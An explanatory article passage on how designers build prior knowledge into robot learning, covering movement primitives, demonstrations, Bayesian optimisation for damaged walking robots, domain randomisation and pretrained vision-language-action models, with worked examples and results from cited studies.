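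A basic primitive can produce only one characteristic path from start to goal. It can't approach a cup from the side when the arm is on the left and from above when it is on the right. Saveriano and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the movement stays predictable where the robot has little data. Policies that depend on the arm's current position instead of a phase can encode different movements in different places, but they need more data and are harder to predict where data are scarce.

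The phase causes its own difficulties. If somebody holds the arm still for a second while the phase runs on, the forcing term will have nearly vanished by the time they let go. The spring alone then pulls the arm toward the goal, perhaps through the vase that the demonstration avoided. Designers can make the phase slow down whenever the arm falls behind, but the right amount of slowing depends on the application. The phase is also very small near the end of the movement. At a phase of 0.01, a weight has to be 100 times larger than at the start to produce the same push.

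Some versions also multiply the forcing term by the distance between start and goal, so that the shape of the movement scales with its length. Gutierrez and colleagues note that the forcing term then has little influence if the start and goal are close together. If a movement ends where it began, such as stirring a pot once and returning to the side, the distance is zero and the robot doesn't move. A later formulation removed this dependence on distance. For movements that repeat, such as walking, designers use a rhythmic version, which settles into a cycle instead of coming to rest. *Dynamical Movement Primitives* (2013) describes both the rhythmic version and the kind that comes to rest.

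### The starting point as a prior

Once the designer has chosen the policy's form, they must choose where the search starts. Many learning methods make small changes to a policy and keep those that raise the return. These methods stop at a nearby local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, which may be much worse than the best policy. More expressive policies are likely to have more local optima. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a demonstration, which can greatly reduce the number of trials if it puts the robot near a good solution.

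A demonstration used as the starting point for learning acts as a prior, even though nobody has written down any probabilities. It looks like a preference bias, because the policy can still represent movements quite unlike the demonstrated one. But a robot that tries only small variations on what it was shown may never collect the data that could overturn this preference, and then the preference works much like a restriction.

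How a person gives a demonstration also adds assumptions. A robot that watches the teacher's body has to allow for the differences between a human arm and its own. The teacher can instead steer the robot by remote control or guide its arm by hand, but both are awkward for fast or skilful movements. Guiding the arm by hand also makes it difficult to record forces as well as positions. With all of these methods, the robot can copy a movement without working out what the teacher wanted to achieve.

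A demonstration can greatly reduce the practice a robot needs. In *Learning from Demonstration* (1996), Stefan Schaal reported an early experiment in which a robot arm learned to balance a pole in a single trial after a person had demonstrated the task for 30 seconds. The designer had also built in an assumption about the task. Kober and colleagues explain that the learner estimated the value of each state, meaning the return it could expect from there, with a formula made of squares and products of the state's variables. This approximation is accurate enough while the pole is within about 15 to 30 degrees of upright.

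They add that the robot could not have learned the task if the formula had left out the products. At the same rightward angle, a pole can be falling further or swinging back at the same speed. Squaring the speed removes its sign, so a formula made only of squares gives both states the same value, even though the pole is recovering only in the second. The angle multiplied by the speed is positive in the first state and negative in the second, so the product lets the robot tell them apart.

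A designer can also write the first policy by hand. In residual learning, the robot keeps this controller unchanged and learns a correction to add to its output:

$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(s) + \pi_\theta(s)$$

The action a is the sum of what the base controller commands in state s and what the learned part adds. If the learned part starts at zero, the robot at first behaves exactly like the base controller. Designers may also limit the size of the correction for safety, which means the robot's actions must stay close to the base controller's even after training. Suppose the base controller pushes a plug straight down and the learned part can shift it sideways by up to 2 millimetres. The robot can learn to cope with a socket that is 1 millimetre out of place, but not one that is 5 millimetres out of place.

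The base policy can come from demonstrations instead of hand-written rules, and many current systems start from a network pretrained on data from many robots.

### Why it helps to know which states matter

A demonstration shows the robot what to do and which states a successful attempt passes through. The states can be more useful to know than the actions.

Suppose a robot has to make 20 choices in a row, each with four options, only one of which is right, and it earns a reward only if all 20 choices are correct. If it guesses at random, it succeeds on average once in 4²⁰ attempts, or about once in 1.1 trillion. Now suppose a teacher has shown it the states along the way, but not the actions, and someone can place the robot in any of those states. The robot starts just before the last choice and finds the right option in at most four tries. Then it starts one step earlier and again needs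 at most four tries, because it already knows the last choice. Working backwards, it learns the whole task in at most 80 tries.

Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) and Bagnell and colleagues' *Policy Search by Dynamic Programming* (2003) formalized the idea. Without guidance, the number of trials a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, as it does in the example. If the learner can start practice from roughly the states a good policy visits, the number grows much more slowly. The problem then becomes a series of ordinary prediction problems, one for each step. Kober and colleagues say that knowing which states matter "dramatically affects the complexity of learning".

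Kakade and Langford's guarantee depends on how often a good policy visits each state relative to how often practice starts there, and it weakens as the largest of these ratios grows. If a good policy spends a tenth of its time in some state and practice starts there one time in a hundred, the ratio is ten, which the learner can make up for with greater accuracy. If practice never starts there, which is much like giving a hypothesis a prior of zero, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is worthless.

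Pure imitation has a related weakness, because it gives the robot no practice in the states its own mistakes lead to. A robot that copies its teacher correctly on 99% of steps has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. After a mistake, it may be in a state that no demonstration covered, where further mistakes are more likely. Kober and colleagues conclude that reliable imitation needs repeated interaction between learner and teacher.

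### The cost of starting from a demonstration

A learner that stays close to what it was shown can miss a better technique, as the history of the high jump illustrates. For decades, the best jumpers crossed the bar sideways or face down, and they and their coaches kept refining these techniques. Then Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic title by going over head first and on his back. Athletes could not easily have reached the Fosbury Flop by gradually adjusting the older styles, because a jump halfway between old and new is worse than either. A learner that keeps only improvements would have rejected each small step toward the flop because it lowered the score.

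Once Fosbury had shown the technique, however, other jumpers soon took it up. For a robot, one demonstration of a different method may help more than a long search around the old one. But somebody has to know the better method already. A teacher who has only seen the older styles will pass them on, and the robot can't tell from its improving scores that a better method exists.

### Combining demonstrations, corrections and practice

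In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present HIL-SERL, a system that uses human help throughout training but lets the robot depart from what people show it. They first trained a classifier to recognise from camera images whether the robot had finished the task, using about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier's output set the reward, which was positive for a finished task and zero otherwise. An operator then gave 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot began to practise. Whenever it got stuck or was heading for trouble, the operator could take over with a hand-held controller and then give control back.

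The system puts demonstrations in one data store, the robot's own experience in another, and the operator's corrections in both. Every training step draws equally from the two stores, so the demonstrations and corrections keep half the weight however long the robot has practised. The algorithm uses them, along with the robot's own experience, to estimate the return from each action rather than as examples to copy, so the robot can choose an action that no person ever showed it.

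Other assumptions made the problem smaller. The robot measured its position relative to where its gripper started, so what it learned in one place carried over to others nearby. In tasks involving contact, a conventional controller limited the forces the robot could produce while exploring.

After training, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every individual task. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training on the real robot, though fitting a timing belt over its pulleys took 6 hours. Policies that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, even though for most tasks they had learned from as many practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. HIL-SERL also finished faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies, which Luo and colleagues attribute partly to discounting. Each HIL-SERL policy had learned only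 one task. A perfect score over 100 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

The team also compared several ways of using human help on three of the tasks: inserting a memory card, using two arms to fit a car dashboard, and flipping an object in a pan. The table shows the success rates as percentages.

| Method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
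| Practice with no human help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 | 46 |
| Learned correction added to an imitation policy | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Practice with a pull towards 200 demonstrations | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| Practice with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without human help, the robot learned none of the tasks in the time available. Demonstrations were enough for flipping, which mostly requires one well-judged movement. The dashboard task, where two arms have to keep adjusting to each other, also needed corrections. The corrections gave the robot human guidance in the states its own mistakes had produced.

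The third row is residual learning. The correction raised the success rate for flipping far above imitation's, but on the other two tasks the robot did worse than with imitation alone. Luo and colleagues blame the base policy, which was already poor at precise work. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence about residual learning on top of a good hand-written controller.

### How close to stay to the teacher

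Several later systems use the same mixture of practice and correction to fine-tune vision-language-action models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) objects that such methods make reinforcement learning handle the entire task instead of dividing it into stages. *ReF-HIL*, by a different team (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines how strongly human actions should constrain the robot's choices.

Their system learns a reference policy from successful human examples and draws a "fence" around the actions that people tend to take in each state. Inside the fence, the robot may choose whichever action promises the highest return. Outside it, the system overrides the robot's own estimate and gives the action a value below that of the reference action, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from it:

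$$Q = B - \left(c + \lVert a - a_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\right)$$

B is the estimated value of the reference action a_ref, and c is the cost of one time step. An action outside the fence can therefore never have a higher estimated value than the reference action, even if its true value is much higher.

The team tested the system on five tasks with a real arm, starting from 20 demonstrations of each. It first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and the final policies succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of 60 trials per task. In the same study, HIL-SERL never exceeded 16.7% success, and it scored zero on inserting a plug into a power strip. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier team's perfect score on a similar task, inserting a USB connector, after 2.5 hours of training. The newer team ran HIL-SERL themselves, on a different robot and different tasks, so the low figures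 may reflect training time or tuning more than the method itself.

Comparisons between versions of the team's own system give more evidence about the drawbacks of staying close to the reference policy. In one version, the team kept the fence but added a constant penalty inside it for departing from the reference action. The task was to route two branches of a cable into their slots. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it. The reference policy, which had learned only from human data, reached 65%. The team trained each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the penalty was as strong after an hour of practice as in the first minute, when the robot still needed the guidance. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, the influence of a prior shrinks as data accumulate.

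The fence raised the success rate on cable routing by 18.3 percentage points, but the robot did better without it on a task that involved fitting a gear. Removing the fence there raised the success rate from 95% to 100%, a difference of only three trials in 60, and cut the average length of an attempt by about half. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that the gear needed only small local adjustments, so the robot had little exploring to do and the fence mainly kept it from improving on inconsistent human corrections.

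## Prior expectations about results and about physics

A demonstration gives a robot one good movement to start from. Designers can instead supply a forecast of how well each possible movement will work, which the robot corrects as it practises. The forecast may cover only results, such as the speed of each way of walking, or the physics that produces them.

### Forecasting the return

In Bayesian optimisation, the robot keeps a model that predicts the return for each setting of its policy's parameters. It uses the model to choose a setting, tries it, and updates the model with the measured return. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, including predictions for settings the robot has never tried. The designers supply two assumptions, the mean and the kernel. The mean is the return they expect from each setting before any trials, and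 the kernel is a formula for how similar two settings are.

After t trials, the predicted return for a setting x is

$$\mu_t(x) = P(x) + \mathbf{k}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\left(\mathbf{y} - P(\mathbf{x}_{1:t})\right)$$

P(x) is the return the prior predicts for setting x. The list y holds the measured returns and P(x₁:ₜ) holds the prior's predictions for the same trials, so the bracket contains the prior's errors. The list k holds the similarity of x to each setting the robot has tried. The table K holds the similarities of those settings to one another, plus an allowance for noise. Using its inverse stops the robot from counting two nearly identical trials as independent evidence. The predicted return is therefore the prior's prediction plus a correction based on the observed errors, weighted by similarity.

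In this invented example, a walking robot with a damaged leg can choose among three gaits. The prior variance is 1 and there is no measurement noise. The prior predicts speeds of 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.28 for B and 0.25 for C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, which is 0.25 less than predicted. B has a similarity of 0.8 to A, so its prediction falls by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, to 0.08. C has a similarity of only 0.1 to A, so its prediction falls by 0.025, to 0.225. The robot therefore tries C next, although the prior predicted that C would be the slowest.

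The robot also has to consider how uncertain each prediction is. The variance is

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

which leaves B with a standard deviation of 0.6 and C with 0.995. A common rule picks the setting with the highest value of μ + κσ, where κ sets how much the robot favours uncertain settings. With κ at 0.05, B scores 0.11 and C scores 0.275. The measured returns do not appear in the variance formula. A robot whose forecast was badly wrong is therefore exactly as sure of its other predictions as one whose forecast was right, unless it also re-estimates the kernel as it goes.

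Many designers use the same mean for every setting, which is still an assumption. If the mean had been zero for all three gaits, A's speed of 0.05 would have been better than expected. B would then score 0.07 and C 0.055, so the robot would try B, a near copy of the gait that had just failed. *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* (Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2017) describes this as a known effect. A mean that is too low makes the search greedy because every real result looks promising, while one that is too high makes the robot explore too much because every real result looks mediocre.

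Designers can also put knowledge into the kernel. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe a kernel for two-legged robots that compares gaits by features known to matter in walking, instead of by their raw parameters. In follow-up work, a neural network learned such a kernel from simulations, and a real robot, ATRIAS, learned to walk in a handful of trials.

### Intelligent Trial and Error

The best-known use of a detailed prior mean is Intelligent Trial and Error, a method for robots that suffer damage, which Cully, Clune and colleagues presented in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Their six-legged robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. Each number could take 21 values, giving about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits. The team reduced this to six dimensions by describing a gait only by the fraction of time each leg spends on the ground. Dividing each fraction into five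 levels gives a map with 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

A program then filled the map using a simulator of the intact robot. It started with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed some of its numbers at random and simulated the result. It kept the new gait if its cell was empty or held a slower one. After 40 million simulated gaits, which took a 16-core computer two weeks, about 13,000 cells held a gait and its simulated speed. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues put the number at about 15,000. This is factory learning, which the designers do once for each robot design.

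When the real robot detects that it has slowed down, it searches the map by Bayesian optimisation, with the simulated speeds as the prior mean. The search requires no diagnosis of the damage. Each trial takes about eight seconds. The robot stops when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait on the map, or after 20 trials.

The table compares the gaits the robot found with a standard hand-designed gait. Speeds are in metres per second, and each learned speed is the median of 40 runs on the real robot.

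| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Learned gait |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg at half length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median recovery took eight trials and 66 seconds. Most runs recovered in under two minutes, as Cully and colleagues claim, but one in twenty took longer than 134 seconds.

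Predictions made for an intact robot can help a damaged one because damage affects some kinds of gait more than others. When the robot lost its middle left leg, the predictions for large parts of the map fell sharply within a few trials. The fast gaits that remained were mostly ones that hardly used that leg.

The kernel determines how quickly predictions collapse. Cully and colleagues varied the distance over which one trial affects predictions for other gaits. At a setting of 0.2, a trial had no appreciable effect on any other gait in the map. At 0.4 it affected 10% of them, and at 0.8 it affected 80%. The robot rarely finished within 20 trials when the range was short, while a long range let it finish sooner but risked rejecting good gaits because of failures elsewhere in the map. The team chose 0.4. The setting had less effect on the final speed, which fell by only 12% from the shortest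 range they tried to the longest.

### What the map and the forecast each contributed

To measure the value of each part of the method, Cully and colleagues removed parts and ran what remained on a simulated robot that had lost one leg. The table gives median speeds in metres per second. Policy gradient improves a policy in small steps.

| Where the robot searched | How it searched | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
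|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Bayesian optimisation with simulated speeds as the prior | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Map | Random choice | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map | Bayesian optimisation with the same mean everywhere | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Map | Policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| All 36 parameters | Bayesian optimisation | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| All 36 parameters | Policy gradient | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The forecast of speeds raised the result after 17 trials from 0.20 to 0.26. Without it, Bayesian optimisation did no better than picking gaits from the map at random, because 17 trials are too few to learn the shape of a six-dimensional space, where trying just two levels in each dimension would take 64 trials.

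Restricting the search to the map made a larger difference. A robot that searched all 36 parameters was still almost immobile after 17 trials, whereas even a random gait from the map was the best of its kind found in 40 million simulations. The map is a restriction bias, because the robot can never choose a gait outside it, while the simulated speeds are a preference bias, which a few bad trials can overturn. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of both, because the same basic simulator produced the map and tested the robot. Only the missing leg and some added noise made the predicted speeds wrong.

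A robot that relies on a map can fail to adapt to damage if the map lacks the postures it needs. In one experiment, a real robot arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin, using a map that stored one posture for each position of the gripper. Under 12 of 14 kinds of damage, the arm came within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in every run. Under the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, because the postures that would have worked were so unlike those used before the damage that the map did not contain them. For one of these two kinds, ordinary Bayesian optimisation without a map ended up closer to the target.

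### Where operators expect the best settings to be

A factory operator may know roughly where the best parameter setting lies without being able to predict the return for any particular setting. *Learning Skill-based Industrial Robot Tasks with User Priors* (Mayr, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets operators express this knowledge as a bell curve over each parameter. The robot scores each setting by its expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero, and then multiplies that score by the height of the operator's curve at that setting. The curve loses influence as trials accumulate, so a wrong guess delays the search but doesn't block it permanently.

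The team tested the robot on three tasks: inserting a peg into a hole, pushing an unevenly weighted object, and moving an arm around an obstacle. Each task had two conflicting goals, such as speed and low contact force. The robot therefore looked for a set of good compromises, and its score measured how much of the range of possible outcomes they covered.

In simulation, the operators' priors raised the final score by about 40% on the pushing and obstacle tasks, compared with Bayesian optimisation without them. They made no difference on peg insertion, an easier task. Choosing settings at random from the operators' curves did much worse on the first two tasks, so the robot's own trials contributed a good deal.

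The team tested peg insertion and obstacle avoidance on a real robot, running each method four times. With the operators' priors, the robot needed less than 30% as many trials to match the final result of the search without priors. The average force during peg insertion was 47% lower, and operators had to step in because of hard collisions about 11 times on the obstacle task instead of 24. A prior built automatically from good settings in simulation reduced these interventions to between four and five, although the operators' priors could eventually produce better results.

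Mayr and colleagues also tried drastically wrong priors, with nearly all their weight at an outer edge of the allowed range. The robot recovered quickly on peg insertion, but the wrong priors generally hindered learning on the other two tasks. The study shows this loss in learning curves, without a percentage, so it can't be compared directly with the 40% gain. Mayr and colleagues think a reasonable operator would be unlikely to make this mistake. A confident but moderately wrong guess is more likely, and their experiments do not cover it.

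### Choosing among several priors

Designers sometimes have several forecasts but cannot know which one applies. For example, a robot may have one forecast for flat ground and another for stairs, but tall grass may hide the steps from its camera. Pautrat and colleagues proposed that the robot choose between the forecasts based on the results of its trials.

The obvious rule would be to pick the prior that fits the results best, but it fails early in learning. The first trials usually go badly, so the best-fitting prior tends to be the one that predicts that nothing works. Pautrat and colleagues therefore multiply fit by the prospect of doing better:

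$$\text{score}(x, P) = \text{EI}_P(x) \times p(\text{results so far} \mid P)$$

The score for a setting x under a prior P is the expected improvement (EI) from x under P, multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) of the results so far under P. The robot tries the setting with the highest score under any one of the priors.

In an invented example, a robot has had several poor trials and scores each prior by multiplying its relative likelihood by the improvement it predicts. A pessimistic prior has a likelihood of 0.6 but predicts an improvement of only 0.01 metres per second, so it scores 0.006. A prior for stairs has a likelihood of 0.2 and predicts 0.10, so it scores 0.02. A prior for flat ground predicts 0.30, but its likelihood is 0.001, so it scores 0.0003. The robot follows the stairs prior. Bayes' rule would have favoured the pessimistic one if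 all three had started out equally probable, because it determines what the robot should believe rather than what it should try.

Pautrat and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated arm with five joints. The arm had ten priors. Nine described how to reach the wrong target, and one predicted zero everywhere. With the rule, the arm came within 15 centimetres of the right target after seven or eight attempts. It needed more than 20 when it had no prior or picked one of the ten at random each time.

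They then gave a simulated six-legged robot several maps each for flat ground and for three kinds of stairs. On the hardest stairs, it did better than a robot given only one map made for those stairs. The rule could choose among five such maps, which differed in quality. When it had no map for the medium stairs, the robot still did better on them than with the flat-ground map alone.

Having the right prior on the list mattered more when the robot was damaged. In simulation, the robot gained from maps for damaged bodies if one of them matched its damage. Otherwise it did only as well as with a map for an intact body. A real robot with a shortened rear leg found faster gaits with the rule even though no map matched its damage, but Pautrat and colleagues repeated that test only five times.

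### Building physics into the robot's model

A forecast of walking speeds doesn't help a robot climb onto a box, because it contains only one number per gait. Some robots instead learn a model of their dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The robot can use this model to simulate any policy and calculate its return on any task. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues consider such methods the most data-efficient. One of them, PILCO, needed less than 20 seconds of practice to learn to swing up a pole on a moving cart. But the curse of dimensionality applies to these models too, so they are difficult to learn for complex robots without prior knowledge.

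Equations of motion can supply much of that knowledge. For a weight on a light rod with a motor at the pivot, the equation is

$$\ddot{\varphi} = \frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi + \frac{u}{m l^2}$$

where φ is the angle from upright, u is the motor's torque, g is the acceleration due to gravity, m is the mass and l is the rod's length. A designer who writes this equation into the model leaves the robot only two numbers to learn. Once it knows them, it can predict the motion at angles it has never visited. A general-purpose network with thousands of weights would need examples from all over the range. The equation is a restriction bias, however. If the real joint has friction or slack in its gears, no values of m and l will reproduce its motion.

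Designers can relax the restriction by making the equations the mean of a Gaussian process:

$$\mu(s, a) = M(s, a) + \mathbf{k}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\left(\mathbf{d} - M(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a})_{1:t}\right)$$

M(s, a) is the next state that the equations or a simulator predict for state s and action a, and d lists the next states the robot has observed. The formula has the same form as the one for gaits. The corrections bring the prediction close to what happened when the robot has nearby data, and the prediction returns to M(s, a) far from any data.

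The robot can also adjust the equations themselves. In one version of the Black-DROPS method, the simulator has tunable parameters, such as the lengths of the robot's limbs, and the robot fits these at the same time as the corrections. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues report that it learned to swing up a two-part pendulum even when the initial parameters were misleading, and did better than a version with a fixed prior. It also enabled a damaged six-legged robot to learn to walk in less than a minute of practice, outperforming Intelligent Trial and Error. Three of the survey's five authors had helped to develop Black-DROPS, so the comparison is not independent.

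### Why a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Policies learned entirely in a simulator often do worse on the real robot, partly because small errors build up and partly because learning searches for the policy with the highest simulated return. That return equals the real return plus the simulator's error, so the search favours policies whose return the simulator greatly overestimates.

Suppose 1,000 policies would all make a real robot walk at exactly 0.20 metres per second, and the simulator's errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best policy in simulation will appear to walk at about 0.36. Searching more policies widens the gap between simulation and reality. With a million policies, the best will appear to walk at about 0.44, but it will still walk at 0.20 in reality.

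A simulator's errors are seldom random, and a policy can learn to trigger the ones that increase its reward. If a simulator lets a foot sink slightly into the floor and then pushes it out too hard, a learner that tries enough gaits will find one that uses the extra energy to bounce forward. It gains nothing by avoiding the error, because its only reward comes from the simulation.

Cully and colleagues' results show mild optimism of this kind. The fastest gaits in their maps reached about 0.40 metres per second in simulation, whereas the intact real robot typically reached 0.32. The rule of stopping at 90% of the best prediction explains only part of the difference, since 90% of 0.40 is 0.36.

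Designers can discourage this exploitation by using a model that represents its own uncertainty. A Gaussian process predicts a range of possible outcomes, so a policy scores well only if it works across most of that range. In another approach, the robot uses a few real trials to learn which policies the simulator predicts accurately, and restricts its search to those. This approach has worked with fewer than 25 real trials in most experiments. According to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, its drawback is that the robot can find only policies that perform similarly in simulation and reality, which favours slow, stable gaits over fast ones.

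### Randomised physics as a prior over worlds

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, in which designers randomly vary the simulator's physical parameters during training. A policy that relies on one exact value of friction will then fail in most simulated worlds. For example, *AdaptManip* (2026), a system for humanoid robots that lift and carry boxes, randomises the robot's mass, the friction of the ground, the strength of the joint controllers, and the size, weight and balance of the box. The policy then ran on a real humanoid without further tuning.

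Randomisation applies Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's formula for the designer's problem, using the simulator to supply the possible worlds. The ranges the designer chooses are therefore a prior over worlds, which gives zero probability to any value outside them and to any effect the designer did not think to vary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that methods that adjust the ranges automatically still have this limit, since they adjust only the parameters somebody selected. Choosing good ranges also takes expertise and tedious trial and error, according to *HyperSim* (2026).

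Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested the effect of making every range very wide, as designers may be tempted to do. They used a pendulum whose mass and length were unknown, and assumed a value of 1 for each when the true values were 2.0 and 1.5. Because the effect of a motor's torque depends on mass times length squared, the same torque moved the real pendulum 4.5 times less than the assumed one. The "real" pendulum was a second simulator with hidden parameters, which allowed ten repetitions of every condition.

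In each measurement trial, the team applied random torques to the target pendulum and recorded its motion. They used the recordings to estimate the pendulum's mass and length, then trained a policy in simulation. Returns in the table are negative because they are sums of penalties, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Measurement trials | Mass and length during training | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
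| 0 | Assumed values | −771 |
| 0 | Random, within 50% of assumed values | −764 |
| 0 | Random, from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | Estimated values | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimated values | −344 |
| 50 | Estimated values | −337 |

In the second row, the simulated mass never rose above 1.5, so the true mass had zero probability. The range in the third row included the true values, but the return was hardly better. Rizvi and Tomar think this is because a single policy for the whole range is mediocre for any particular pendulum. They add that it may also have needed longer training. A policy with memory could in principle estimate the pendulum's mass during the first few swings and adapt, but the standard form of the algorithm they used trains policies that react only to the current state.

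Ten measurement trials removed most of the loss. Once the team had any measurements, adding randomness around the estimates made the policy worse, and the widest range of randomness reduced performance by 165 to 198 points.

The experiment was unusually favourable to measurement because only two numbers were unknown and the training simulator used the same equations as the target. Rizvi and Tomar point out that on real robots the main errors come from effects such as unmodelled friction, slack and delays, which no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Randomisation may be more valuable there. Even in their own tests, it helped significantly when the team had no measurements and the true values lay further from the assumed ones.

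Several recent systems fit some parts of the simulation to recordings of the real robot and randomise others. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) sends wave-like commands to each joint of a real arm and hand, records the response, and tunes the simulated joint's stiffness and damping until it moves the same way. It then randomises the mass, friction and bounciness of the objects the hand will hold, which nobody can measure in advance for every object. *VIRAL* (2025) fits a humanoid's simulated fingers to recordings of the real ones because the hand's high gear ratios made the two behave very differently. It also randomises the camera's position, which varies between robots and can drift over time on a single robot.

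Designers can also mix real data into the training. *Physical AI* reports an experiment that combined real demonstrations with data from simulated scenes, some of which resembled the real task without copying it exactly. Across six real tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, the average success rate rose from 45% to 83%. Real demonstrations include the effects of friction, slack and delay even if the simulator omits them, so they can correct some of the errors that randomisation does not.

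## Pretrained models as priors

The engineers who built the six-legged robot's map and the pendulum's simulator chose every equation and range themselves, so they could list their assumptions. Many robots now get most of their starting knowledge from a large network that a company has trained on images, text and recordings of other robots. Such a network also favours some actions over others before the robot has tried anything, but these biases come from the training data and nobody has a list of them.

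### How a vision-language-action model is made

A vision-language-action model turns camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction into motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one, which has about 5 billion weights and comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

Its designers started with Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion weights that somebody else had trained to connect pictures with text. This first stage supplies knowledge of what things look like and what words mean. If a person tells the robot to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", it can choose the spoon because text and images from the web connect spoons with soup. But the vision-language model had not been trained to move an arm.

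Knowledge of movement enters in the second stage. The designers add a smaller network called an action expert, with 860 million weights in π0.7, and train the whole model on recordings from many kinds of robot. Training looks for the weights θ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\; E\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here o is the recent camera images and joint positions, C is the context, which includes the instruction, and a is a "chunk" of the next H actions. If the model gave the recorded chunk a probability of 0.5, the logarithm is −0.7, and if it gave 0.01, the logarithm is −4.6. The formula ignores whether the recorded action was good, so the model learns the demonstrators' bad habits along with their skills.

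The action expert generates a chunk by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in five steps until they form a plausible movement. Because the starting numbers differ each time, the same scene can lead to different movements. If half the demonstrators passed a vase on the left and half on the right, the robot can pick a side, whereas a network that predicted the average movement would steer into the vase.

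In the third stage, called fine-tuning, the designers adapt the model to a particular robot or task, usually by training it further on a few demonstrations. The model learns about the particular gripper, kitchen or brand of coffee machine at this stage, and practice on the real robot may follow.

### What the designers still choose

Designers used to include only recordings of good demonstrations, because a model that imitates a mixture of careful and clumsy attempts becomes partly clumsy itself. Ai and colleagues also included failures, mediocre demonstrations and attempts by earlier models, and labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. These labels are part of the context C. When the robot works, the designers always request a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached.

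To test the labels, the team sorted its laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on all of them, with and without labels. Adding more data lowered the average quality of the demonstrations. Performance still kept improving with labels, but it could get worse without them, because the model then had no information about which demonstrations were poor.

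The designers also choose the action format. π0.7 can command either joint angles or the position of the gripper, depending on a word in the context. A chunk has 50 steps, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a new chunk. At 50 steps a second, it may act for half a second on a plan made from older images. This matters little for folding a towel, but a glass can slip out of a gripper in less time.

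Designers can also change the training objective. In π0.7, they prevented the action expert's errors from altering the weights of the vision-language model. That model instead learns from an easier version of the task, in which actions are a sequence of symbols, much like words. Other designers train the network to predict future video as well as actions, and call the result a world-action model. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) explains how this lets a robot learn from recordings of people. A video of somebody pouring tea shows how the tea will move, so the network can use it to learn to predict what happens next. But the video contains no commands for a robot's motors, so those still have to come from robot demonstrations.

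### What pretraining adds and where it falls short

Nvidia presented GR00T 2, a world-action model, in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), its training data included 402,730 hours of video from cameras on people's heads, 10,184 hours of people using hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of robots under remote control. The head-camera video made up about 92% of these hours.

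Nvidia tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised, chosen from those on which the model exceeded 80% success after five demonstrations. It succeeded in 40% of attempts with no demonstrations of the task, 71% with one and 95% with five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record, and fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on one graphics card. Because of how Nvidia chose the tasks, the success rate after five demonstrations was almost certain to be high, and it doesn't predict how the robot would do on a randomly chosen task. The rise from 40% to 95% still shows how much a few minutes of task-specific data can add to a pretrained model.

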